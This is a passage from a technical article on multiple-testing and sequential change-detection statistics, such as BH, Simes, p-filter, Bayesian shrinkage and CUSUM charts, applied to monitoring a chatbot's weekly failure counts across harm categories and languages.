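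With three categories selected, the company runs BH at 0.00375 on the 500 cells in each. A cell then needs twelve failures to raise an alarm on its own. Eleven are enough if two cells in the category have that many, and ten are enough if seven do. In general, the p-value threshold is 0.0000025 multiplied by the number of selected categories and by the number of alarms in the category being tested. The threshold for BH on the whole grid is 0.0000025 multiplied by the total number of alarms. The two thresholds are the same when every selected category has the same number of alarms.

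The two methods differ when alarms are spread unevenly across categories. Suppose 20 medical advice cells have ten or more failures each, and two other categories have one cell each with twelve. BH on the whole grid raises 22 alarms, which lowers the threshold for an alarm to ten failures in every category. Benjamini and Bogomolov's rule also sets the threshold at ten in medical advice, but a lone cell in either of the other two categories still needs twelve. This prevents the distortion that Efron found when he pooled the two halves of the brain scans.

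### A failure that disappears in the category total

Suppose a fault raises the number of cases of dangerous medical advice from 2 to 20 a week, but only in the Portuguese cell. The probability of 20 or more failures in an unchanged cell is about 6 in 100 trillion, so any of the earlier methods would raise an alarm at once.

The category total barely changes, because the other 499 cells still have about 998 failures between them and the expected total rises only from 1,000 to 1,018. That rise is about 0.6 standard deviations, since a Poisson count with a mean of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32. In an ordinary week, the probability of a total of 1,018 or more is 0.29. If no other category is flagged, this one needs a p-value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which requires at least 1,098 failures. The chance of reaching that total is less than 1%, so the company will almost never look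 at the Portuguese cell. For the expected total to reach 1,098, the cell would need about 100 failures a week, fifty times its baseline.

Smaller groups dilute a failure less. If the company first tested each harm in each language, the Portuguese medical advice group would have 20 cells and 40 expected failures. The total would rise from 40 to 58, which has a p-value of about 0.004. But the grid has 1,000 such groups, so a group would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, and the search would still stop too early.

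Katsevich and colleagues call this the dilution effect and say it is a problem for every top-down method. *More Specific Signal Detection in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* proposes a two-step search of brain scans and acknowledges that the method loses sensitivity to weak signals when a region fails the first test. Geneticists have the same problem when they look for pairs of genes only among genes that have an effect of their own. Goldstein and colleagues point out that this screening misses pairs that have a joint effect when neither gene has a visible effect alone. Similarly, a chatbot fault that appears only when a user asks for medical advice in Portuguese in one product could leave every broad total looking normal.

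### Simes: letting one cell speak for its category

The company can keep the hierarchy and change how it tests the category. Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, use a combined p-value that Simes proposed in 1986. For a group of n cells, the company sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position k by n/k, and takes the smallest result. This is also the lowest level at which BH would raise any alarm in the group. For the ten p-values in the earlier example, the combined p-value is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002. The combined p-value is valid if the cells are independent or positively dependent.

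For the medical advice category, the Portuguese cell alone brings the Simes p-value down to at most 500 × 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 3 in 100 billion. This is well below the threshold for flagging the category, so the company goes on to test the category's cells.

A summed total does better when many cells rise slightly. If the failure rate rises by a fifth in all 500 cells, the expected number of failures per cell rises from 2 to 2.4, and hardly any cell looks unusual. But the expected total rises by 200, which is more than six standard deviations. The next table shows how often each test would select the category in one week if the other 39 categories were quiet.

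| Change in the category | Selected by its total | Selected by Simes |
|---|---|---|
| One cell rises tenfold | 0.7% | 98% |
| 10 cells triple | 4% | 18% |
| 25 cells triple | 53% | 40% |
| 50 cells triple | over 99% | 65% |
| All 500 cells rise by a fifth | over 99% | 0.4% |

Katsevich and colleagues chose their tests on similar grounds. In one simulation they used Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values in a group, so that weak signals could add up. They recommended the Simes test for groups where only a few members were likely to have changed.

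The company can also use both tests, by doubling the smaller of the two p-values for each category. It would then detect the tenfold rise in 96% of weeks instead of 98%, and still almost always detect a 20% rise in every cell. This seems worthwhile, since the company doesn't know in advance which kind of failure will occur. If the test on the total raises an alarm but no test on a single cell does, the alarm should go to someone who can investigate the whole category.

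Simes prevents the hierarchy from hiding a raised failure rate in a single cell, but it doesn't make a smaller increase easier to detect. If only one category signals, its Simes p-value must be at most 0.00125, so a lone cell needs a p-value of at most 0.00125/500 = 0.0000025, which takes twelve failures. Bonferroni and BH set the same threshold for a lone cell on the whole grid, so the chance of detecting a tripled rate in the Portuguese cell alone is still 2%.

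Extra levels do not change this. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) extends Benjamini and Bogomolov's rule to any number of levels with a procedure called TreeBH. To get the testing level for a family, the company multiplies q by the share of hypotheses that signalled in each family above it on the same branch. Suppose there are 40 categories, each split into 25 languages and each language into 20 cells, and one hypothesis signals at each step. The level for the cells is 0.05 × 1/40 × 1/25 = 0.00005, and dividing by 20 gives 0.0000025 again. If the company calculates every group's p-value with Simes' method, starting from the bottom, and uses the same target at each level, every family it opens will contain at least one alarm.

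### Testing categories and cells together

Instead of working from the top down, the company can put the 40 category totals and the 20,000 cells on one list and test all 20,040 at once. A single cell still needs twelve failures to raise an alarm, because 40 extra tests hardly change the threshold. The Portuguese cell raises an alarm whether or not its category total does.

As described above, removing a category alarm when one of its cells also raises an alarm can increase the share of false alarms. Katsevich and colleagues solve this problem with Focused BH. For each possible p-value cut-off, the company estimates the number of false alarms as in ordinary BH, but divides it by the number of alarms left after removing the redundant ones. It then uses the largest cut-off at which this ratio is at or below the target. On a tree, this controls the FDR of the shortened list if the p-values are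 positively dependent, which is a reasonable assumption here because a category total rises when its cells do.

Researchers tested several methods on health records from about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, looking for diseases linked to one genetic variant. The 3,265 disease codes formed a tree, from broad classes down to specific diagnoses. Yekutieli's procedure found only one association, because the links were scattered over many branches. BH applied only to the most specific codes found 20, and Focused BH found 24. Ordinary BH found 28, but it doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate once redundant findings are removed. Nobody knows exactly which of these associations are real, so the counts alone don't show that the longer lists are better.

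The simulations are more informative because the true signals were known. Katsevich and colleagues planted 50 signals in a disease tree of 19,154 codes, nearly the size of the grid. Yekutieli's procedure had more power than Focused BH when all 50 were in one branch, and less when they were spread over several branches or scattered at random. A hierarchy may also bring no benefit. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies* reports that using the evolutionary tree of bacteria improved neither power nor FDR control.

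A company worried about localized failures is safer using one combined list than a top-down search. The top-down search is more useful for following up a category already known to be failing, as in the two-week example.

### When the groups cross

In a tree, each group belongs to only one larger group. The grid isn't a tree, because the Portuguese cell belongs to a harm category, a language, a product and a customer segment, and none of these contains another. The company can force the cells into a tree by choosing an order, such as category first and language second. But that order splits a fault that affects everything in Portuguese among 40 categories, while putting language first would split a fault in medical advice among 25 languages.

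Testing each grouping separately can produce contradictory results. Barber and Ramdas give an example with 20 p-values in four groups. BH applied to the groups selects a group that contains no individual alarms, while BH applied to the individual p-values raises an alarm in a group that wasn't selected. If the contradictory results are deleted afterwards, the FDR guarantee no longer holds.

Their p-filter tests all the groupings together. Each grouping is a layer, and the individual cells form a layer of their own. A cell raises an alarm only if it passes a threshold in every layer:

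1. Calculate a Simes p-value for every group in every layer.
2. Start with each layer's threshold at its target FDR, such as 0.05.
3. List the cells whose own p-value and whose groups' p-values are all at or below their layers' thresholds.
4. For each layer, multiply the threshold by the number of groups and divide by the number of groups with a listed cell. If the result is above the target, lower the threshold until it is not.
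5. Repeat until no threshold changes.

Lowering one threshold can remove cells from the list and leave fewer groups in another layer, so the company usually must go through the layers more than once. If the p-values are positively dependent, the final list controls the FDR in every layer, so on average at most 5% of the listed cells, 5% of the listed categories and 5% of the listed languages are false. A listed language counts as false if none of its cells has really risen.

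A single alarm easily passes every layer. The next table shows the thresholds when only one cell remains on the list, and the p-values that a cell with twelve failures would produce for the groups that contain it.

| Layer | Groups | Cells in each | Threshold | Simes p-value from twelve failures in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 20,000 | 1 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000014 |
| Harm category | 40 | 500 | 0.00125 | 0.00068 |
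| Language | 25 | 800 | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| Product | 5 | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |

Unlike BH, the p-filter can also guarantee FDR control when the company merges alarms. If a judge update causes several alarms in Portuguese, they count as one in the language layer, and the FDR guarantee for that layer covers the merged list, as long as the company chose languages as a layer in advance. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* found the same weakness of BH in genetics, where controlling the FDR over all the tests did not control it for the list of genetic variants.

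The p-filter can miss isolated failures that BH would find when there are many alarms elsewhere. At the same target for individual cells, it can only remove alarms from BH's list. Barber and Ramdas simulated a 100 × 100 grid of tests with two solid blocks of real signals and 15 isolated signals, each alone in its row and column. BH found many more of the isolated signals but raised alarms in too many unchanged rows and columns. The p-filter controlled the FDR for single tests, rows and columns, and had similar power over all the signals together. A safety team that cares most about isolated failures might therefore use the p-filter to organize its list and keep the removed alarms on a second list without FDR control.

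### Giving some cells more weight

Hierarchies treat all cells in a group alike, but some failures matter much more than others. The company can divide each p-value by a weight before it applies Bonferroni or BH, so cells with a weight above 1 need less evidence for an alarm. The weights must sum to the number of tests. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) traces the Bonferroni version to Rosenthal and Rubin in 1983. The proof for that version is again the union bound, since the thresholds still sum to 0.05.

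Suppose the company gives each of 1,000 severe-harm cells a weight of 10. These cells use 10,000 of the total weight of 20,000, leaving about 0.53 for each of the other 19,000 cells. A severe-harm cell's Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0000025 to 0.000025, and an ordinary cell's falls to 0.0000013. These changes have a small effect on detection because p-values fall quickly as failures increase. The table shows the chance of detecting a fivefold rise in one week.

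| Weight of severe cells | Severe cells need | Chance of detection | Other cells need | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 failures | 30% | 12 failures | 30% |
| 4 | 11 failures | 42% | 12 failures | 30% |
| 10 | 11 failures | 42% | 13 failures | 21% |
| 19 | 10 failures | 54% | 14 failures | 14% |

A weight of 4 is clearly better than 10 here. It lowers the number of failures required in severe cells just as much, and the other cells still require twelve because the original threshold was slightly looser than twelve failures needed. The company should therefore convert its weights into failure counts before adopting them. How many ordinary failures it should be willing to miss to find one more severe failure depends on the harm each would cause.

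*False discovery rate control with compound p-values* cites proofs that weighted BH also controls the FDR for independent or positively dependent tests if the weights are fixed in advance. The company can base the weights on earlier data if those data are independent of this week's p-values. It can't raise a cell's weight after seeing this week's count, because that would make it easier to flag the cells that already look worst.

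### Similarity instead of groups

*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) replaces groups with a kernel, which measures how similar any two hypotheses are. On the grid, the company could treat Portuguese as close to Spanish and the mobile app as close to the website, without arranging them in a tree. The method then uses the results of similar cells to help estimate how likely each cell is to be unchanged.

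It also handles p-values that come from a small amount of reference data. Suppose the company doesn't trust the Poisson distribution and instead compares each cell's count with the same cell's counts over the past 52 weeks. Even if this week's count is the highest, the p-value is 1/53, or about 0.02, which is too high to be useful on a grid of 20,000 cells. Perets and Mannor cite guidelines that suggest about 10,000 reference samples per test for 1,000 tests. Collecting that many weekly counts would take almost 200 years. Their method works directly with the number of reference samples at least as extreme as the new result, and it needs fewer reference samples because it shares evidence between similar cells.

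They propose two decision rules. The first uses similarity only to choose which cells to consider. It ranks those cells by a local false discovery rate calculated without similarity, and raises alarms in that order while the average rate stays below the target. The second uses similarity in the ranking itself. It is more powerful if the similarity measure is right, but its FDR can exceed the target by an amount that depends on how much a single result changes the estimates.

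Perets and Mannor state that the first rule controls the FDR exactly, even if the similarity measure is badly wrong. That claim seems too broad, because the rates used for ranking are averages for the whole grid. If a bad similarity measure admitted only cells from a healthy region, a few would still have low rates by chance, and every resulting alarm would be false.

Similarity also helps little with a localized failure. If several Spanish cells are failing, their results make a modest rise in the Portuguese cell more credible. But if the fault affects only the Portuguese cell, normal results in similar cells make the rise look more like chance. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool estimates across segments, have the same tradeoff.

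## Pooling estimates across segments with little traffic

Every cell on the grid so far has had 20,000 conversations a week, but real traffic is uneven. Suppose the Icelandic counterpart of the Portuguese cell has only 5,000. At the baseline rate, it should average 0.5 cases of dangerous medical advice a week, and the Portuguese cell should average two. This week they have three and 20 cases, respectively. The Icelandic count is much weaker evidence of a change, although the cells look similarly bad on a dashboard, at six and ten times their baselines. If the rate hasn't changed, a cell of the Icelandic size still has three or more cases in 1.4% of weeks, so about 14 of 1,000 such cells would reach that count each week by chance. A cell of the Portuguese size would practically never have 20 by chance.

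Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, estimate each cell's rate jointly with the rates of similar cells. The company assumes that the true rates come from a common distribution, the prior, and the model pulls each cell's estimate towards the middle of it. This pull, called shrinkage or partial pooling, is strongest for cells with little data.

### The gamma-Poisson estimate

Let θ be a cell's true failure rate divided by its baseline, so that θ is 1 in an unchanged cell. If the cell has E expected failures, its observed count y follows a Poisson distribution with mean θE. The usual prior for θ is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which has a mean of a/b. Leaving out constants, the two formulas are

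prior: θ^(a−1) × e^(−bθ)

probability of the count: θ^y × e^(−Eθ)

Bayes' rule multiplies them, which gives θ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+E)θ). This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + y and rate b + E, and its mean is the pooled estimate:

(a + y) / (b + E).

The prior therefore works like extra data, adding *a* to the observed failure count and *b* to the expected count. With *a* = *b* = 10, it adds ten failures to each count, which is equivalent to adding 100,000 ordinary conversations.

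| Cell | Observed failures | Expected failures | Raw ratio | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 13/10.5 = 1.24 |
| Portuguese | 20 | 2 | 10 | 30/12 = 2.5 |

The estimate is a weighted average of the cell's own ratio and the prior mean. The weight on the cell's own ratio is E/(b + E), which is 5% for the Icelandic cell and 17% for the Portuguese one.

Shrinkage reduces chance alarms because a high count in a small cell barely moves the estimate. Suppose the company raises an alarm when the model's probability that θ is above 1 is at least 95%. A cell with full traffic then needs nine failures to trigger an alarm, compared with six for an uncorrected test at 0.05. The unchanged grid produces about 5 false alarms a week instead of 331.

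Drug regulators face the same problem with reports of side effects. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) considers tables with millions of cells, most of which hold a count of 0 or 1, and recommends an empirical Bayes model, which estimates its prior from the data. A US FDA white paper with figures from 2014 describes routine use of a gamma-Poisson method on drug reports. In one of its plots, a single report at 10,000 times the expected number shrinks to a score near 1. The method still finds real problems, and it was the only one to detect a signal of fever-related seizures in young children after a flu vaccine in the 2010–11 season.

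But shrinkage also lowers the estimate when the increase is real. If the Portuguese cell's rate has truly risen tenfold, an estimate of 2.5 badly understates the problem. More failures in the same week would not fix this, because the cell's own ratio has a weight of 17% however high it is. With 200 failures, a hundred times the baseline, the estimate would be only 17.5.

### A model with two kinds of cell

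The gamma prior assumes that cells vary continuously around the baseline. A more natural assumption for a monitoring grid is that nearly all cells are unchanged and a few have failed badly. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) uses such a model for studies of thousands of genes, where most genes have little or nothing to do with the disease being studied.

Suppose 1 cell in 1,000 has ten times its baseline rate and the others are unchanged. A count of y is then 10^y × e^(−9E) times as probable in a failing cell as in an unchanged one. For the Icelandic cell, this ratio is 1,000 × e^(−4.5), or about 11. The odds of failure were 1 to 999 before the company saw the count, so they are now about 11 to 999, a probability of 1.1%. The Portuguese cell's count is about 1.5 trillion times as probable if the cell is failing, so the chance that its rate is unchanged is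 less than one in a billion.

The two-group model also gives better estimates of the rates if its assumptions are right. When we average over both possibilities, the Icelandic ratio is about 1.1 and the Portuguese ratio stays at 10. The model shrinks the Icelandic estimate more than the gamma prior does because the evidence for it is weak, and it hardly shrinks the Portuguese estimate, which has strong evidence behind it.

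### The local false discovery rate

The probability that a particular cell is unchanged, given its count, is its local false discovery rate. It is 98.9% for the Icelandic cell and practically zero for the Portuguese one. In general,

local FDR at y = p₀ × f₀(y) / f(y),

where p₀ is the share of unchanged cells, f₀(y) is the probability of exactly y failures in an unchanged cell, and f(y) is the same probability for a cell picked at random from the whole grid.

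The ordinary FDR covers every cell at or above a threshold, and Efron shows that in the two-group model it equals the average of those cells' local FDRs. The next table gives both for cells with two expected failures, still assuming that 1 cell in 1,000 has a tenfold failure rate.

| Failures | Chance that a cell with exactly this count is unchanged | Share unchanged among cells with at least this count |
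|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | 19% |
| 10 | 87% | 4.5% |
| 11 | 40% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6% | 0.1% |

Flagging every cell with ten or more failures keeps the FDR just under 5%, yet a cell with exactly ten failures is probably a false alarm. The FDR is low because it averages over all flagged cells, and most failing cells have around 20 failures and are nearly certain to be real.

Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, measured the same gap for q-values. A test's q-value is the lowest FDR level at which it would raise an alarm, but people often read it as the chance that the alarm is false. In a simulation of 3,000 tests, 150 with real effects, alarms with a q-value of 25% were false about half the time. They also define the local rate without a prior. For counts, it is the expected number of unchanged cells with y failures divided by the expected number of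 all cells with y failures.

The company can estimate this ratio without knowing how large the failures are. In an average week, about 3.8 unchanged cells should have exactly nine failures. If 19 cells have nine, about a fifth of them are probably unchanged. Efron makes the same calculation for 17 genes whose results fall in a narrow range. Chance alone would put 2.68 genes in that range, so the local rate is 16%.

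Efron suggests a cutoff of 20% on the local rate for reporting a result, but admits that the choice is subjective. The best cutoff depends on how serious each kind of error is. In his examples, this cutoff corresponds to an ordinary FDR between 5% and 15%. In *Rejoinder* (2008), he accepts a suggestion to combine the two measures, using the FDR to choose which results to list and the local rate to show how certain each one is.

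The support line procedure of Soloff and colleagues directly limits the risk that the last alarm on the list is false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and raises alarms for the first k, choosing the k that maximizes α × k/m minus the k-th p-value. For the ten p-values in the earlier example, it raises two alarms at α = 0.05 and six at 0.2. If the p-values of unchanged cells are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the last alarm is false is at most α. Xiang and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when p-values can take only certain values, as the grid's do, although adding a small random amount to each p-value can restore it.

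These probabilities also show how many real differences a list misses. Efron compared 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. About 422 genes seemed to differ between the groups, but only 51 had a local rate of 20% or less. He expected a repeat of the study to produce a different list of about 50, with hardly any overlap. The same happens in the grid when 100 cells have tripled rates and the threshold is nine failures. Each week's list includes about 15 of those cells, but any two weeks' lists share only about two of them, so an alarm that disappears the next week may still have been real.

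### Does pooling replace the correction?

Gelman and colleagues argue for using a multilevel model, which shrinks estimates toward each other, instead of a multiple-testing correction. When cells differ little, the model pulls their estimates together faster than it narrows the uncertainty around them, so fewer differences look significant. They simulated coaching programmes with slightly different true effects at eight schools and compared all 28 pairs of schools. At least one difference was significant in 47% of 1,000 simulations with separate estimates, and in 5% with the multilevel model. The significant differences were in the right direction 89% of the time with the multilevel model, compared with 63% with separate estimates.

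The simulation drew the true effects from the same normal distribution that the model assumes, so it supports the argument only where the model fits. Multiple testing also still needs a correction, which now depends on the prior and adjusts to the number of tests only if the company estimates the prior from the data. With the gamma prior fixed at a = b = 10, doubling the number of unchanged cells doubles the false alarms from five to ten. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) compares fixed and estimated priors in models that choose among many possible explanatory variables. With a fixed prior probability of one half for each variable, adding irrelevant variables sometimes made the others look more convincing. Estimating that probability from the data kept the number of false positives small as variables were added.

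Suppose 20 of the 20,000 cells in the two-group model are failing, and the company adds 180,000 unchanged ones. The estimated share of failing cells falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The probability that a cell with eleven failures is really failing then drops from 60% to 13%, though its own data are the same. This drop is a multiple testing penalty, much like Bonferroni's. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian multiple testing for longitudinal performance stratification* (2010), such a penalty may not apply to other results from the model, so the company shouldn't assume that it also corrects the estimated size of a rise.

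### Are the cells alike?

Pooling assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that the company has no reason before seeing the data to expect a higher rate in one cell than in another. Suppose all 20 failing cells belong to one product with 4,000 cells. Pooling over the whole grid gives a cell with eleven failures a 60% chance of truly failing. That chance should be 88% for cells in the failing product and zero for all others. The same distortion arose when Efron pooled brain scans, because a combined rate is a mixture of the separate rates.

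*Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (Berry and Berry, 2004) deals with this by adding levels. Its model groups side effects by body system, such as the heart or the skin, and then links the body systems. Side effects share some information across body systems and more within the same one. The code in *My implementation of Berry and Berry’s hierarchical Bayes algorithm for adverse events* gives each body system its own probability that a drug has no effect on a given side effect. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials* (Xia, Ma and Carlin) extends the model to Poisson rates, which suit the grid.

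If we replaced body systems with harm categories, each category would have its own share of failing cells. If 1 in 20 medical advice cells seemed to be failing, the chance that the three Icelandic failures reflect a real problem would be 37% instead of 1.1%. Grouping cells this way would not raise the chance for a failure in a category where no other cells seem to be failing.

The grid's categories also cross its languages, products and customer segments. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating a similar structure of outcomes, treatments, sexes and racial groups as "120 exchangeable groups". In a study with eight sites and eight tests, they gave each site and each test its own effect. The same approach on the grid would give each category, language, product and customer segment its own effect, for a total of 40 + 25 + 5 + 4 = 74, plus a deviation for each cell. A fault across all Portuguese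 cells would appear as a language effect, but a fault in only one of them matches no group effect, so it has to appear in that cell's own deviation, which the model shrinks towards zero.

Gelman and colleagues reply that classical corrections also treat all comparisons alike. Bonferroni does use the same threshold for every comparison, but its guarantee holds even when the cells differ, while the probabilities from a pooled model may be inaccurate in that case.

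### Is the tail of the prior right?

A prior's tail determines how much a very high count can raise the estimated rate. Suppose the company fits the gamma prior to the spread of counts across the grid in a week when only the Portuguese cell has failed. The other 19,999 cells vary no more than chance predicts, so the fitted prior is very narrow, with a and b near 250. The Portuguese cell had 20 failures, but its estimate is only about 1.07. Under the model, the probability that the cell's rate has risen is less than 90%, so a 95% rule raises no alarm, even though the count has a p-value of 6 in 100 trillion.

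Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, propose priors with heavier tails, in which each cell has its own scale. Estimates for small counts still shrink, but those for very large counts stay close to the counts. In simulations where 5% of the rates were unusually high, the gamma model's 95% intervals contained those rates only 70% to 81% of the time. The heaviest-tailed prior raised this to about 91%. On violent crime in 2,855 Tokyo neighbourhoods, the new priors identified several hotspots that the gamma model either missed or showed as weaker, while the estimates for most other neighbourhoods were similar. The simulations are the stronger evidence because the true risk in each neighbourhood is unknown.

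The two-group model avoids the narrow gamma prior but requires an assumption about how much the failure rate rises in a failing cell. Efron's approach of counting cells avoids that assumption only when many cells have similar counts. For a lone cell with ten failures, the chance of a real rise is 52% if failing cells fail at three times their baseline rate, 77% at five times and 13% at ten times. The last figure is lowest because a cell failing at ten times its baseline rate should have about 20 failures. A company that doesn't know how large the rises will be should spread the prior over several sizes.

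Even a correct model does little to help detect a modest rise in one cell. If 1 cell in 1,000 is failing and the company uses Efron's 20% cutoff, a cell with full traffic needs eleven or twelve failures to raise an alarm, depending on the assumed size of the rise, compared with twelve under Bonferroni. With an assumed tenfold rise, the Icelandic cell needs six failures instead of the seven Bonferroni requires, which increases the chance of detecting such a rise in one week from 24% to 38%. The same rise in the Portuguese cell would trigger an alarm 98% of the time.

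## Repeating the tests every day or week

If the company misses a rise one week, the rise will often still be there the next, so testing again gives another chance to detect it. Each repeat also adds another chance of a false alarm, and the corrections described so far cover only the 20,000 cells tested in a single week.

If no failure rate has risen, weekly Bonferroni tests at 0.05 raise a false alarm somewhere on the grid in 2.7% of weeks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.973⁵², or 76%. The chance is practically the same under BH, which behaves like Bonferroni when no rate has risen. With daily tests, each cell has 0.29 expected failures a day and needs six to trigger an alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 365 days rises to 99%.

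The company could count every cell in every week as a separate test, which makes 1,040,000 tests a year. Bonferroni's threshold then rises from twelve failures to fourteen, and the chance of any false alarm during the year stays below 5%. But the company has to choose an end date in advance, and a cell whose failure rate has tripled would take more than five years on average to raise an alarm, because it reaches fourteen failures in only 0.36% of weeks.

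### Charts that accumulate evidence

Much of that delay occurs because each test ignores earlier weeks. Six failures in one week are weak evidence of a change, but six a week for a month are strong evidence. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe the same weakness in the first industrial control charts, which Walter Shewhart designed in the 1920s. Those charts used only the latest observation, so they were slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

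Suppose the company wants to detect a tripling in the Portuguese cell. A week with x failures is 3ˣ/e⁴ times as probable with six expected failures as with two. The CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios and goes back to zero whenever the sum turns negative:

new score = max(0, old score + 1.10x − 4)

The score rises in weeks with four or more failures and falls otherwise. At the baseline failure rate, the weekly change averages −1.8, so the score stays near zero. If the failure rate triples, the weekly change averages +2.6.

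The Shiryaev-Roberts chart multiplies the ratios instead:

new score = (1 + old score) × 3ˣ/e⁴

This is like betting one new dollar against the null hypothesis every week and leaving all earlier winnings in the bet. The CUSUM keeps the evidence from the most suspicious starting week, while the Shiryaev-Roberts chart adds up the evidence from every possible starting week. Here are both scores for five weeks in which the rate triples after the first:

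| Week | Failures | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.1 | 74 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 11.5 | 120,000 |

No week reaches nine failures, so a weekly test with that threshold would have stayed silent throughout.

Engineers usually set a chart's threshold by its average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. In an unchanged cell, the bets behind the Shiryaev-Roberts chart make no profit on average, so the expected score when the chart stops equals the expected number of dollars staked. One dollar is staked each week, so a chart that stops at a score of b or more runs for at least b weeks on average. For the CUSUM, whose score is a logarithm, Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of eᵇ on the ARL.

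If the reviewer can handle five false alarms a week, each of the 20,000 charts needs an ARL of 4,000 weeks. The Shiryaev-Roberts threshold is therefore 4,000, which the Portuguese cell in the table crosses in week 4. On average, a chart takes about four weeks to raise an alarm after the failure rate triples. The weekly test at nine failures also produces about five false alarms a week, but takes six and a half weeks to detect the same change.

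A longer ARL adds little detection delay. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound on the delay of any method, which for long run lengths is roughly the logarithm of the ARL, divided by the average evidence gained per step. In the Portuguese cell, a tenfold increase in the ARL adds less than a week. Evidence accumulates in proportion to traffic, so detection is slower in small cells. The Icelandic cell has a quarter as many conversations, so detecting a tripling there would take about three months at the same threshold.

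The company also has to choose how large an increase the chart should be designed to detect. A chart designed to detect a tripling drifts downwards unless the rate has risen by at least 82%, so it will almost never detect a smaller increase. That may be acceptable, since the company may not want alarms for small increases.

### Reporting at the first alarm

An ARL describes one chart, or a whole set of charts when nothing has changed. It doesn't measure what share of the company's alarms will be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a finite ARL rules out any useful limit on the FDR if the company uses the data to decide when to report.

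The proof starts from the case where nothing has changed. If the ARL is finite, the first alarm will eventually arrive with probability one. If the company reports at that moment, every alarm in its report is false. The false discovery proportion is therefore always 1, and so are the FDR and the FWER. A longer ARL, even one of 10,000 steps, only postpones this report.

The result is consistent with the earlier guarantees, which apply to a week chosen in advance. On the quiet grid, BH has an FDR of about 3% in week 30 because that week's list is usually empty. But a company that waits for the first week with an alarm excludes all the empty lists that kept the average low.

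This is a worst case, and a service with frequent real failures will do much better. But the company can't know in advance how frequent they will be, and a monitoring team naturally reports when an alarm appears. To claim that "no more than 5% of our incident reports are false", the company would therefore need evidence about how often real failures occur, as well as a correction for multiple testing.

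### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas replace the fixed limit with one that grows with time. Their measure, error over patience, is

(error at the time of the report) / (expected time until the report),

at its highest over all patterns of change and all rules for deciding when to report. The error can be the FDR, the FWER or the PFER. If the company keeps this ratio at or below α for the FDR, a rule with an expected wait of B steps has an FDR of at most αB. The ARL is also at least 1/α.

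They use e-detectors to control the ratio. An e-detector is a running score that works like an e-value, except that its expected value in an unchanged cell can be as high as the expected time until the company stops, whatever stopping rule it uses. The Shiryaev-Roberts score and the CUSUM without its logarithm both meet this condition.

Their version of BH, called e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to these scores. With K streams of data, the company finds the largest r for which the r-th highest score is at least K/(αr), and raises alarms for the r streams with the highest scores. The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that an unchanged stream's expected score is at most the expected wait instead of 1, so the FDR is at most α times the expected wait.

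In the paper's main example, a team watches 100 streams for up to 400 steps and wants an FDR of at most 5% whenever it reports. It sets α to 0.05/400, or 0.000125. To find the score each stream needs to raise an alarm, the team divides 100 by α, which gives 800,000, and then divides that by the number of alarms. The required score is 800,000 for one alarm, 80,000 each for ten, and 16,000 each for fifty.

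On the grid, a 5% limit for one year sets the threshold for a single cell at 20,000 × 52/0.05 = 20.8 million. A score can get that high because it multiplies every week. The next table compares these charts with weekly Bonferroni tests at fourteen failures. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm during a quiet year to at most 5%.

| Rise in one cell | Average wait with weekly tests | Average wait with charts that look for a tripling |
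|---|---|---|
| Twofold | about 250 years | over 30 weeks |
| Threefold | over 5 years | about 7 weeks |
| Fivefold | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Tenfold | 1.1 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The charts are far better at detecting moderate, lasting rises but slightly worse at detecting very large ones, because a single week triggers an alarm by itself only if it has at least nineteen failures. A company that worries most about sudden large failures could run both methods and give each half of the 5%.

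The charts are also more sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the baseline is set at 2 failures a week but unchanged cells average 2.2, the weekly tests raise about three times as many false alarms as they would with the correct baseline. For the charts, the increase is roughly tenfold, because they add the same small error to the score every week.

The guarantee holds only if each week's bet is fair given everything the company has already seen in every cell, though the scores may depend on one another. If a disease outbreak reaches Spanish users a week before Portuguese ones, the Spanish counts predict a high Portuguese count, and the Portuguese bet is no longer fair. The guarantee also covers only the cells above the threshold at the time of the report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open what happens when a team removes a cell after an alarm, or when the same cell can fail repeatedly, so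 their result does not cover a company that repairs a fault and restarts the chart.

### How the methods performed in simulations

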